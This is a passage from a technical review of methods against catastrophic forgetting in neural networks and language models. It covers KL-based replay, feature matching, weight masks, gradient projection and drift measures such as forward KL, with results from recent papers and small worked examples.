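*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) compares 18 methods on a sequence of ten tasks covering 54 kinds of radar signal. All the methods used the same network design, and their settings were chosen using separate tuning data. In one version of the test, the system was given each signal's task and used that task's own output layer. In the other, all 54 classes shared a single output layer. The scores below are F1 scores, which reflect both missed detections and false alarms, after five passes through each task's data.

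| Method | Separate output layers | Shared output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 25.3 | 0.9 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 57.3 | 1.0 |
| EWC | 59.3 | 0.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 67.0 | 8.3 |
| Replay | 67.3 | 40.5 |
| Training on all tasks together | 73.0 | 72.5 |

With separate layers, the output penalty beat both weight penalties by more than seven points and almost matched replay, without storing any old data. After a single pass, its lead over EWC was only 1.5 points, less than the typical variation between runs. As with FROMP, the advantage came from learning new tasks better, even though scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 11.1 points with Learning without Forgetting and only 1.2 with EWC.

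With a shared layer, the new classes displaced the old ones. Neither weight penalty did noticeably better than ordinary fine-tuning, and the output penalty did only a little better. Every successful method trained the network directly on stored old signals, so the network learned to tell old and new classes apart. An output penalty is still useful alongside replay. With separate layers, a KL penalty on the stored examples raised the replay score from 67.3 to 71.9.

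### Text that the model generates itself

A language model also uses a single output layer for every task, which makes new-task prompts a poor place to compare outputs. The new data trains the model towards one answer to a prompt while the penalty pulls it towards the old one. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) tried something similar in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, training on each new prompt twice, once with the new answer and once with an answer from the original model. It worked poorly, which they attribute to pushing the model in different directions on the same input.

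Unlike an image classifier, though, a language model can generate its own comparison inputs. The forward KL over whole texts is

KL(reference ‖ new) = average over texts x from the reference of [ ln p_ref(x) − ln p_new(x) ]

The first term does not depend on the new model's weights, so minimising the KL is the same as sampling texts from the reference and training the new model on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Bansal and Sanghavi avoided favouring any topic by giving the reference model only the special token that marks the beginning of a text. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on mathematics and an 8-billion-weight reasoning model on medicine. In both cases, replaying these samples preserved old abilities better than a penalty on weight distance, LoRA or averaging the old and new weights. For OLMo-1B, it also did better than replaying some of the real pre-training data.

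*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho et al., 2026) compares next-token training on replayed text with a penalty on the full KL at each position. On text sampled from the reference model, the two have the same gradient on average, but the next-token gradient is noisier. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL gradient for the first token's logit is always −0.1. The next-token gradient is −0.2 when the sampled text contains the first token and 0.8 when it contains the second, which also averages to −0.1. If both models give the tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the KL gradient is zero, but the next-token gradient is still −0.1 or 0.9, depending on which token was sampled.

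The first experiment trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks. Replay eliminated the forgetting, even though a frozen copy of the model generated all the old examples. The second experiment pre-trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting on both real and self-generated text, and next-token replay led to slightly more. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

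The two kinds of replay gave different results in the largest test, in which Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Llama's pre-training data is not public, so for replay they used either text generated by Llama or the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both. Next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

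This is probably because next-token training treats the text as a target, so the model has to learn OLMo's data as well as Verilog. With a KL penalty, the text only supplies the inputs on which to compare the two models, and the reference model's outputs are the target. A developer without the original data can therefore use other broad text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports virtually no forgetting with substitute data and a sufficiently strong KL penalty.

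A model with no spare capacity can't learn more without forgetting something, however well the comparison inputs are chosen. Marek and colleagues pre-trained two copies of a six-million-weight model on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first copy improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

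### Comparing internal features

An output penalty can also compare the activations inside the two models. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call their version LDIFS, for ℓ₂ distance in feature space:

D = average over new training images of |Φ_θ(x) − Φ_θ₀(x)|²

Φ(x) joins activations from several layers into one long vector. Using only the last layer worked much less well.

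CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, was fine-tuned on ten image tasks. A new linear classifier was then trained on its features for each of the other datasets to test what it could still recognise. After CLIP learned house numbers, its average accuracy on the other datasets fell by 8.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.1 with L2-SP and 0.3 with LDIFS. Across the ten tasks, LDIFS preserved more than L2-SP in eight and learned the new task better in nine.

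LDIFS also outperformed Learning without Forgetting, which uses the same kind of comparison inputs. After three tasks in sequence (house numbers, small photographs and aerial scenes), average accuracy on six other datasets had fallen by 4.2 points with Learning without Forgetting and risen by 0.1 points with LDIFS. The test somewhat favours LDIFS because it uses a fresh classifier, which depends on the features and not on the old outputs.

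Matching features can also be stricter than necessary. Moving the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) leaves every output unchanged but doubles the value passed between its layers, so LDIFS would penalise the move. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* describes one looser method, projected functional regularization, which puts a small extra network between the features before comparing them so that the model can still learn.

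*From Weights to Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once, and then compares those features. Weight penalties constrained the next task's features almost as much as the protected task's features. The feature penalty constrained the next task's features only 43% to 61% as much, which left the model more room to learn.

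### Inputs outside the comparison set

The main objection to output penalties is that they directly protect behaviour only on the comparison inputs. Protection does spread to similar inputs, because their outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. For example, if the linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has (3, 0.1) as its only comparison input, changing the weights by (−0.01, 0.3) leaves the output for that input unchanged. The same change alters the output for the similar input (2, 0) by only −0.02, but alters the output for the dissimilar input (0, 1) by 0.3.

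A memory of examples leaves most directions in weight space unconstrained. Benjamin and colleagues' 1,024 images have ten outputs each, so near the reference they can constrain at most 10,240 directions, about 2% of the total for a network with roughly 478,000 weights. Moving the weights along most of the other directions probably does no harm on similar images, as Lanzillotta and Hofmann found in their digit networks. It can do harm on dissimilar images, as when Learning without Forgetting lost 7.3 points after training on digits.

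Matching internal features seems to extend the protection to inputs outside the fine-tuning data. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images and compared features only on those images, the features also stayed close to the originals on small photographs and traffic signs. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one type of model, and all the inputs were images.

Kernel methods like FROMP make better use of a small memory, but the kernel covers only the stored examples, so it cannot make up for a whole kind of input missing from the memory.

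Self-generated text covers a far wider range, with each kind of text appearing about as often as the model produces it. If an ability appears in one text in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 texts has about a 90% chance of missing it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that replaying self-generated text demands more of the model than replaying stored data, because the model has to be able to generate its old knowledge.

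The prompt also determines which behaviour the samples cover. Given only the beginning-of-text token, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. These samples resemble its pre-training data more than conversations with users. They protected performance on knowledge tests well, but they may be less effective at protecting behaviour that appears only in conversation, such as refusing a harmful request.

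Developers can add conversations to fill this gap. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model, on new data mixed with three kinds of replay: conversational examples generated by the original model, outputs from its reasoning mode and part of its original post-training data.

A developer cannot use the penalty's value to identify behaviours that the comparison inputs missed, because training reduces drift on those inputs. To find out how much the model's outputs have changed elsewhere, the developer has to measure drift on inputs that the penalty did not use.

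## Freezing weights and restricting update directions

A penalty makes drift costly, but training will still accept drift if the gain on the new task is large enough. A developer can instead forbid some movement altogether. The simplest way is to freeze chosen weights with a mask m, which has one entry per weight:

θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ ∇L_new(θ)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a weight with a mask value of 0 does not change and a weight with a value of 1 trains normally. An importance-weighted penalty would have the same effect if the scores were infinite for the frozen weights and zero for the rest. Instead of choosing λ, the developer has to decide which weights to freeze, and how many.

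### Choosing weights by size or movement

Wang, Liang and Peng (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, choose the weights that move most in a trial run. Their method, Core Parameter Isolation, briefly fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each task i and scores weight j by

|θⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ − θ₀,ⱼ|

The top 1% of weights form the task's core. The method copies each task's core weights into one model and blends the other weights. It then trains that model on a sample of every task's data, one group of tasks at a time, while keeping the cores of earlier groups frozen.

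In one test, Llama 2 with seven billion weights learned school mathematics and then general instruction-following. Its mathematics score fell by 24.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.2 with a staged schedule and 5.7 with core isolation. The gains in instruction-following were similar, at 13.4, 12.6 and 12.2 points respectively. Wang and colleagues compared core isolation only with the other two methods, so their results don't establish that the weights that moved most were the right ones to freeze. Freezing a random 1% might have done as well. Like Synaptic Intelligence, their importance score misses important weights that barely moved in the trial.

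The size of a weight is available without a trial run. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use it in SPIDER, a method for models that handle images and text. SPIDER computes two numbers between 0 and 1 for each weight: I, from its original size, and G, from its accumulated gradient on the new task. A weight may train only if G is greater than I. Its mask value M is then G / (G + I), divided by the average over the trainable weights and capped at 1. After each step the method sets

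w ← M · w + (1 − M) · w₀

In a test on captioning photographs, ordinary fine-tuning lowered a three-billion-weight model's average on four earlier benchmarks from 61.4 to 47.0, while SPIDER lowered it to 55.4. SPIDER also produced a higher caption score, 83.5 compared with 66.7. It outperformed a weight-distance penalty, training a random half of the weights, and three methods that combine the old and new weights (Grafting, DARE and Tailor). The penalty lowered the average on the earlier benchmarks to 39.3, which is worse than using no penalty and suggests that this baseline was badly tuned.

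Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of SPIDER separately. Training a random half of the weights gave 51.7 on the earlier benchmarks, and training the smallest half gave 52.5, so choosing by size was barely better than choosing at random. Training only the weights whose G exceeded I gave 52.7, and the graded mask accounted for the rest of the improvement. The mask works much like a penalty, because it pulls weights back towards their old values at every step. If M stays at 0.9 and a weight keeps taking steps of size s in one direction, it never gets more than 9s from its starting value.

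Selection can also take place after training. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, fine-tune a model normally and then reset most of its weights to their original values. They keep the changes ΔW with the highest scores:

S = |ΔW| − average|W₀| · |ΔW| / |W₀|

The formula favours large changes but subtracts a term for changes that are large relative to the original weight. With Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cut the average on four general benchmarks from 62.0% to 14.0%. Pruning restored the average to 62.4% and raised RTE accuracy from 89.0% to 89.7%. LoRA averaged 62.0% on the general benchmarks and scored 86.6% on RTE. Pruning also did better than using an L1 penalty, averaging the old and new weights, or applying either of two methods that limit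 which weights can change (V-SoftMask and CoFiTune). On a reading test, LoRA learned the task slightly better than pruning did but forgot slightly more.

The score can be rewritten as |ΔW| · (1 − average|W₀| / |W₀|), which is positive only if the original weight is larger than average. The method therefore tends to keep changes to large weights, whereas SPIDER tends to freeze large weights and train small ones. Both methods reduced forgetting, so size alone is probably not a reliable sign of importance. The deletion experiments by Subramanian and colleagues also suggest this.

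### Choosing weights by their effect on outputs

Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, start from the change in output that they want to avoid. Suppose the weight Wᵢⱼ carries the activation hⱼ into node i. Changing the weight by Δ changes the node's input by Δ · hⱼ. If Jᵢ lists how the model's outputs respond to that input, the outputs change by about |Jᵢ| · |Δ| · |hⱼ|. The score replaces the unknown Δ with the weight's own size:

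Sᵢⱼ = |Jᵢ| · |Wᵢⱼ| · |hⱼ|

This formula estimates the effect of deleting the weight. That effect can be equal for two weights even when the output is far more sensitive to one of them, as in the earlier two-weight network at (2, 0.5). Fine-tuning makes small changes and rarely deletes a weight, so the weight's size may not belong in the formula.

Model-Dowser needs no old data because it averages its scores over 64 prompts that the model generates from random tokens. To avoid computing a separate gradient for every output, it gives each output a random sign, adds the signed outputs and squares the gradient of the sum. If a node raises two outputs by 3 and 4, the signed sum is ±7 or ±1, and the average square is 25, the same as 3² + 4². The method then freezes the highest-scoring 90% of weights in each layer.

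Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B to classify the pictures in ImageNet-R.

| Method | Average on six earlier benchmarks | New-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 61.0 | 16.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.2 | 89.7 |
| DARE | 28.0 | 89.8 |
| Tailor | 41.6 | 84.3 |
| SPIDER | 48.4 | 89.3 |
| Grafting | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| Model-Dowser | 57.4 | 88.8 |

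Model-Dowser had the best balance here, on image captioning, and with a smaller model, NVILA-Lite-2B. But it trained 10% of the weights, while SPIDER trained about half. A comparison with random masks of equal size on NVILA-Lite-2B separates the effect of which weights are trained from the effect of how many. New-task accuracy was between 90% and 93% in every row.

| Share of weights trained | Earlier benchmarks, random choice | Earlier benchmarks, Model-Dowser |
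|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 13.8 |

When 10% of the weights were trained, choosing them at random saved 40.7 points, compared with 42.8 for Model-Dowser. The choice of weights mattered more when half or three quarters of them were trained. If a selection rule has only been shown to beat ordinary fine-tuning, most of its advantage may therefore come from training fewer weights.

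### When the inputs to frozen weights change

Freezing a weight fixes its value, but its input can still change as earlier weights are trained. If w₂ in the two-weight network stays at 1 while w₁ moves from 1 to 2, every positive output doubles.

*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) proposes DEFT, which freezes the neurons that contribute most to the network and cuts every connection into them from trainable neurons. The trainable neurons can still use the frozen neurons' outputs. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested whether the cuts matter by taking an image network trained on 100 kinds of object and training it further on house numbers. Aguilar ranked neurons by the size of their outgoing weights multiplied by their typical activation.

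With 70% of the neurons frozen and the incoming connections cut, accuracy on the old task was 57.3% with Aguilar's ranking and 52.1% with DEFT's, compared with 32.6% after unrestricted fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The networks with frozen neurons still reached about 81% accuracy on house numbers. When the connections stayed open, Aguilar's ranking did no better than a random choice with 40% of the neurons frozen, and did worse with 70%. Cutting the connections helped only when enough neurons were frozen. With 40% frozen, accuracy on the old task was 18.5%, lower than with the low learning rate.

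Language models are harder to divide in this way. Their layers all read from and add to one running representation, the residual stream, so a change in an early layer can reach every later one. For this case, Aguilar scores a weight by how much a small update to it would disturb the outputs:

rᵢ² · average of xⱼ²

Here xⱼ is the weight's input and rᵢ estimates how strongly the next layer passes on a change in node i. The score, called drift-value, omits the weight's own size because Aguilar assumes that common optimisers move all weights by similar amounts. Computing it requires only a forward pass on a few prompts.

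Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts. In every table row after the second, Aguilar froze all the attention weights, which move information between words. In the last five rows, Aguilar also froze 35.2% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Wanda and RIA, two scores from pruning research, combine a weight's size with its input.

| What stayed frozen | Lowest accuracy on three old tests (%) |
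|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 57.7 |
| Nothing | 26.3 |
| Attention only | 35.6 |
| Attention and a random choice | 42.6 |
| Attention and the top RIA scores | 42.9 |
| Attention and the top Wanda scores | 45.8 |
| Attention and the top drift-values | 50.2 |
| Attention and the top empirical Fisher scores | 51.1 |

The model learned about 99% of the facts in every case. The two rules based on sensitivity did best, with too small a difference between them to favour either. Even the better one lost 6.6 points, although all of the attention weights and a third of the feed-forward weights were unchanged. A vision model learning to recognise three-dimensional shapes at a deliberately high learning rate lost much more. Its accuracy on photographs fell from 72.8% to 44.0% with drift-value and to 18.7% with a random mask. Freezing the whole network and adding new neurons kept accuracy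 on photographs at 72.5%, and accuracy on the new task was only slightly lower, at 86.8% compared with 88.2%.

Abilities also share weights. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that most weights hold knowledge common to several tasks and only a few are specific to one. This causes a conflict in Core Parameter Isolation when two tasks' cores overlap, because a shared weight can keep only one task's value.

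The set of important weights can also change during training. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, freeze the 1% of weights with the highest running average of squared gradients and choose this set, or mask, again every 500 steps. In Llama 3 8B, 44.7% of the weights in either the first or the last mask were in both. For masks of equal size, this means that 38% of the protected weights changed, though Lin and colleagues take it to mean that more than half did. Accuracy on school mathematics was 61.8% with moving masks, 59.2% with a fixed mask chosen in trial runs and 55.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

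It is less clear that the moving mask protects old abilities. The running average keeps 99% of its value at each step, so after 500 steps the earlier gradients have less than 1% of their original influence. Soon after a switch of task, the mask mainly protects the weights that the current task uses most. The gain may come partly from blocking unusually large updates. Aguilar offers more direct evidence that scores go out of date. After 160 epochs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a fixed Fisher mask kept 4.3 points less than a fixed drift-value mask, but recomputing the Fisher scores every 20 epochs left no clear difference. In three other settings, even the fixed masks showed no clear difference.

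### Removing protected directions from the gradient

Masks can only block updates to individual weights, but some harmful changes involve many weights at once. Gradient projection instead blocks updates in chosen directions. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) describes the original version, Orthogonal Gradient Descent, from 2020.

The developer first computes the gradient of each protected output with respect to the weights, using the old model and old inputs. Each gradient is the direction in which that output changes fastest. The developer then converts these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions u, each of length 1, that span the same space. At every step on the new task, training computes the usual gradient g, subtracts its component along each protected direction and updates the weights with what is left:

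g⊥ = g − Σ (uᵀg) u

θ ← θ − η · g⊥

The directions have to be perpendicular to each other. *FOGO* (2026) and *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) both write the formula with the raw stored gradients, which is correct only if those gradients are already perpendicular. If the same gradient appeared twice, the formula would subtract its component twice, and the update would move the weights the opposite way along that gradient.

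In the two-weight network, removing the part of an update that lies along the old output's gradient protects that output only to first order. At (1, 1), the output for x = 1 is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). Suppose the new task's gradient is (−3, −1). Subtracting its component along (1, 1), which is (−2, −2), leaves (−1, 1), so a gradient descent step with learning rate η moves the weights to (1 + η, 1 − η). The output is then (1 + η)(1 − η) = 1 − η².

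| Step size η | New weights | Output after projection | Output without projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (1.01, 0.99) | 0.9999 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 8 |

Projection protects outputs to first order, meaning that it removes the part of the change proportional to η but leaves the part proportional to η². Taking many small steps doesn't solve the problem if the protected direction stays the same. Ten steps of 0.1 along (1, −1) also end at (2, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. After the first step, at (1.1, 0.9), the output's gradient is already (0.9, 1.1), so the developer would have to keep the old inputs and recompute the protected directions during training.

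For small weight changes, projection has the same effect as an infinitely strong penalty on changes to the protected outputs. *Muon-OGD* (2026) presents the projected step as the best one for the new task among steps perpendicular to every protected direction. The paper also describes two less restrictive methods, GEM and A-GEM, which only require that the loss on stored examples doesn't rise, so they allow changes that improve the old task.

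A stricter version works layer by layer. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) describes updates that don't change a layer's output on any earlier input. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, this means ΔW · x = 0. If every layer meets this condition, the network's outputs on those inputs stay exactly the same, however large the step. The first layer's output doesn't change, so the second layer receives the same input as before, and so on. However, the condition leaves less freedom to learn. In the two-weight network, each layer has only one input, so this rule would freeze both weights and forbid even the harmless move to (2, 0.5).

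Storing protected directions is a serious obstacle for language models, because a thousand directions for a model with seven billion weights come to seven trillion numbers. The developer also seldom has the pre-training data needed to compute them. *Beyond Retention* (2026) reduces the storage needed by estimating the protected directions inside LoRA's matrices from a small set of anchor examples. As with an output penalty, any behaviour missing from those examples has no direct protection.

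### Splitting weights into removable components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced another way to find what an ability depends on, called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. The method writes a network's weights as a sum of components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + …, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. It required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks more accurately.

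Its successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), decomposes a small language model with 67 million weights. It breaks each weight matrix into pieces of the form UVᵀ, where V determines which inputs the piece responds to and U determines what it adds to the layer's output. A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing all or part of a piece with importance 0 should not change the model's output.

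Pieces count as unimportant only if removing any combination of them is harmless. If one piece raises an output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Training therefore tests random combinations of removals and searches for the most damaging ones.

The method found about 10,000 active pieces in 24 matrices, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. This would suit protecting rare abilities, because the method measures importance for each input instead of averaging it across inputs. But the decomposition is not yet reliable enough to guarantee protection. When a 20-step search looked for damaging removals among the supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 nats, and with 160 steps it reached 25 nats.

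Nobody appears to have used such components to choose what to protect during fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues list two related ideas as future work: expressing fine-tuning gradients in terms of the components, and restricting LoRA to the directions of chosen components. They also edited one component by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. LoRA trained on 947 examples, with a KL penalty on the surrounding text, made the same change with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited manual editing.

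Freezing the important components would not solve the problem of changing inputs. Removal tests of importance also measure only the effect of shrinking or deleting a component, while fine-tuning can enlarge it or change its output. A component that is safe to delete for some input may therefore be unsafe to train.

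## Which measures of drift predict lost abilities

After further training, a developer wants to know which old abilities the model has lost, but cannot test them all because nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do. A measure of drift could substitute for the missing tests if it rose reliably with forgetting, and it would be most useful if computing it required no old data.

### The candidates and how to estimate them

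The L1 and spectral norms need only the two sets of weights. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, while the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix could stretch an input. The Fisher-weighted distance also needs inputs to estimate the importance scores. Activation change compares the values passed between layers when both models process the same inputs.

Computing output measures also requires running both models on the same inputs. In the earlier example, where probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 became 0.8 and 0.2, the forward KL is 0.037 nats. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is 0.1. The share of changed answers is the fraction of inputs on which the models' most likely answers differ, so this input would not add to it.

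A KL figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per reply. The forward KL for whole replies is the sum of the per-token KLs, averaged over replies from the reference model. At 0.037 nats per token, a reply of 200 tokens has a KL of about 7.3 nats. Whole-reply KL therefore grows with reply length, even if the per-token KL stays the same.

Measured drift also depends on which inputs are used. Comparing outputs on old-task inputs directly tests whether the old behaviour has changed, but developers often lack those inputs. They always have new-task inputs, but outputs on these can stay the same while outputs on other inputs change, as in the earlier linear example.

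### Forward KL on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, make the strongest case for a single measure, the forward KL on new-task inputs. They started by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from an outside source. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and raises the probability of those that earn a reward, in this case for being correct. They used each method to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

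Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs to explain the difference than are practical with a language model, so they built a small test called ParityMNIST. A network gets a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so the task, like writing a reply, has many equally good solutions.

They trained a three-layer network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity. They used 15 learning rates and kept checkpoints from the middle of training, which gave about 500 networks for each method.

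For each measure of drift, a fitted quadratic curve predicts forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of drift | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted weight distance | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L1 norm of the weight change | 0.34 |
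| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

The two supervised versions differed in how much they forgot at a given accuracy, but both fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against KL. The share of weights that changed depended on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, many of the small updates in reinforcement learning are lost to rounding, so most weights appear unchanged. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

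Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether keeping KL low reduces forgetting, since a good fit does not prove that it does. They constructed the labels that solve the task with the least drift, which they call the oracle. Suppose the starting network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The oracle drops the odd digits and rescales the rest, so each even digit gets 0.2. The reverse KL from the starting network is then ln(0.2/0.16), or 0.22 nats. Labelling the image 0 every time would give a reverse KL of ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats.

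The paper's formula for the oracle minimises forward KL, which is strictly infinite here because the oracle gives the odd digits no probability. The rescaled labels exactly minimise reverse KL, so this slip does not affect the experiment. Supervised training on the oracle's labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused roughly as much forgetting as that network had shown, so the labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

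The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates, pointing out that the errors average zero. But the errors of an ordinary least-squares fit always average zero, so a zero average is not evidence that the scatter is only noise.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close

On-policy training uses the model's own current outputs. If the model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones, the result is its old distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, which is the oracle's rule. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the model that produced it. They also prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the closest perfect solution, under conditions that neural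 networks do not generally meet. The proof concerns reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better.

In a comparison of four training objectives on the chemistry task, the two on-policy objectives stayed closer to the original model and forgot less, whether or not they used wrong answers. This suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it is on-policy, not because it usually also lowers the probability of wrong answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also traced the advantage to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests. Supervised training forgot much less when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data, but generating them only once, before training, was not enough.

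### Was the comparison fair?

The measures in the table of fits differ in the inputs they used, as well as in whether they compare weights or outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues estimated the Fisher scores on the old task and the output distances on the new one. Only the Fisher scores contained information about the abilities at risk, which should have favoured the Fisher-weighted distance, so its R² of 0.58 is a poor result.

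A likely reason is that Fisher scores describe the network only near its old weights. The highest learning rate in the experiment was more than 300 times the lowest, so many of the networks probably moved beyond the region where the scores are accurate. KL compares the outputs of the finished network, so it doesn't require the weights to stay near their old values.

The table has no entry for KL on the clothing pictures or for Fisher scores computed from digits, so we cannot use it to separate the effect of measuring outputs from that of choosing new-task inputs. New-task KL may also have worked unusually well on this network because digits and clothing share the same ten outputs. Training that pushes every even digit towards output 0 could easily push some clothing towards it too. In a language model, chemistry answers and computer code also share an output layer, but they mostly use different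 tokens.

Raw activation distances may also understate how well changes in activations predict lost abilities. Values inside a network can change a lot without affecting its outputs, as in the two-weight network. In the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues instead measured which random Wikipedia paragraphs each model represented as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. The table of fits does not include this measure.

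### Mixed results in language models

Across 18 runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL on the new task and forgetting, so a straight-line fit accounts for 27% of the variation in forgetting. The runs trained two small language models on three tasks (following instructions, answering knowledge questions and solving an arithmetic puzzle). Each run used one of three methods, which were reinforcement learning, training on the model's own correct answers and training on a larger model's answers.

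Much of the weakness comes from pooling tasks whose KL values are on very different scales. Supervised runs had a KL of 3 to 48 on the knowledge questions and 797 to 1,255 on the puzzle. Values that large are probably sums over whole replies, in which case longer replies would raise them. Within each task, the published figures give correlations of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90.

These higher correlations mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning, with low KL and little forgetting, and the two kinds of supervised training. KL is much worse at distinguishing between those two kinds. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the higher KL forgot less. Because of the scale problem, a KL limit that works for one task may also be far too loose or too strict for the next. One model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a KL of 3.0 after training on knowledge questions, but only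 3.0 points at a KL of 25.0 after training on instructions.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested whether per-token KL on the training text predicts forgetting in mathematics and instruction-following. Their models learned new facts from documents. When the documents were invented news stories, all four correlations between KL and forgetting were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical articles, three of the four were negative, from −0.40 to −0.55, and the other was 0.39.

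Each correlation is based on only six runs, so the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.54 extends from about −0.5 to 0.9, and none of the eight correlations is clearly different from zero. The biomedical articles also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. In one of the two models, ordinary fine-tuning on them did not change the instruction-following score at all. The study is therefore weak evidence against a link between KL and forgetting, though it does not support a strong link.

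A more basic limit is that a single KL value on the new task can't show which old abilities a run will harm. After training on the news stories, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 49.9% to 24.5%, while its score on multi-step reasoning puzzles rose slightly. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities that had gained most from post-training, the stage that teaches a pre-trained model to follow instructions and reason, generally lost the most. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Knowing where an ability came from may therefore help a developer decide what to test.

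### Drift on the old task

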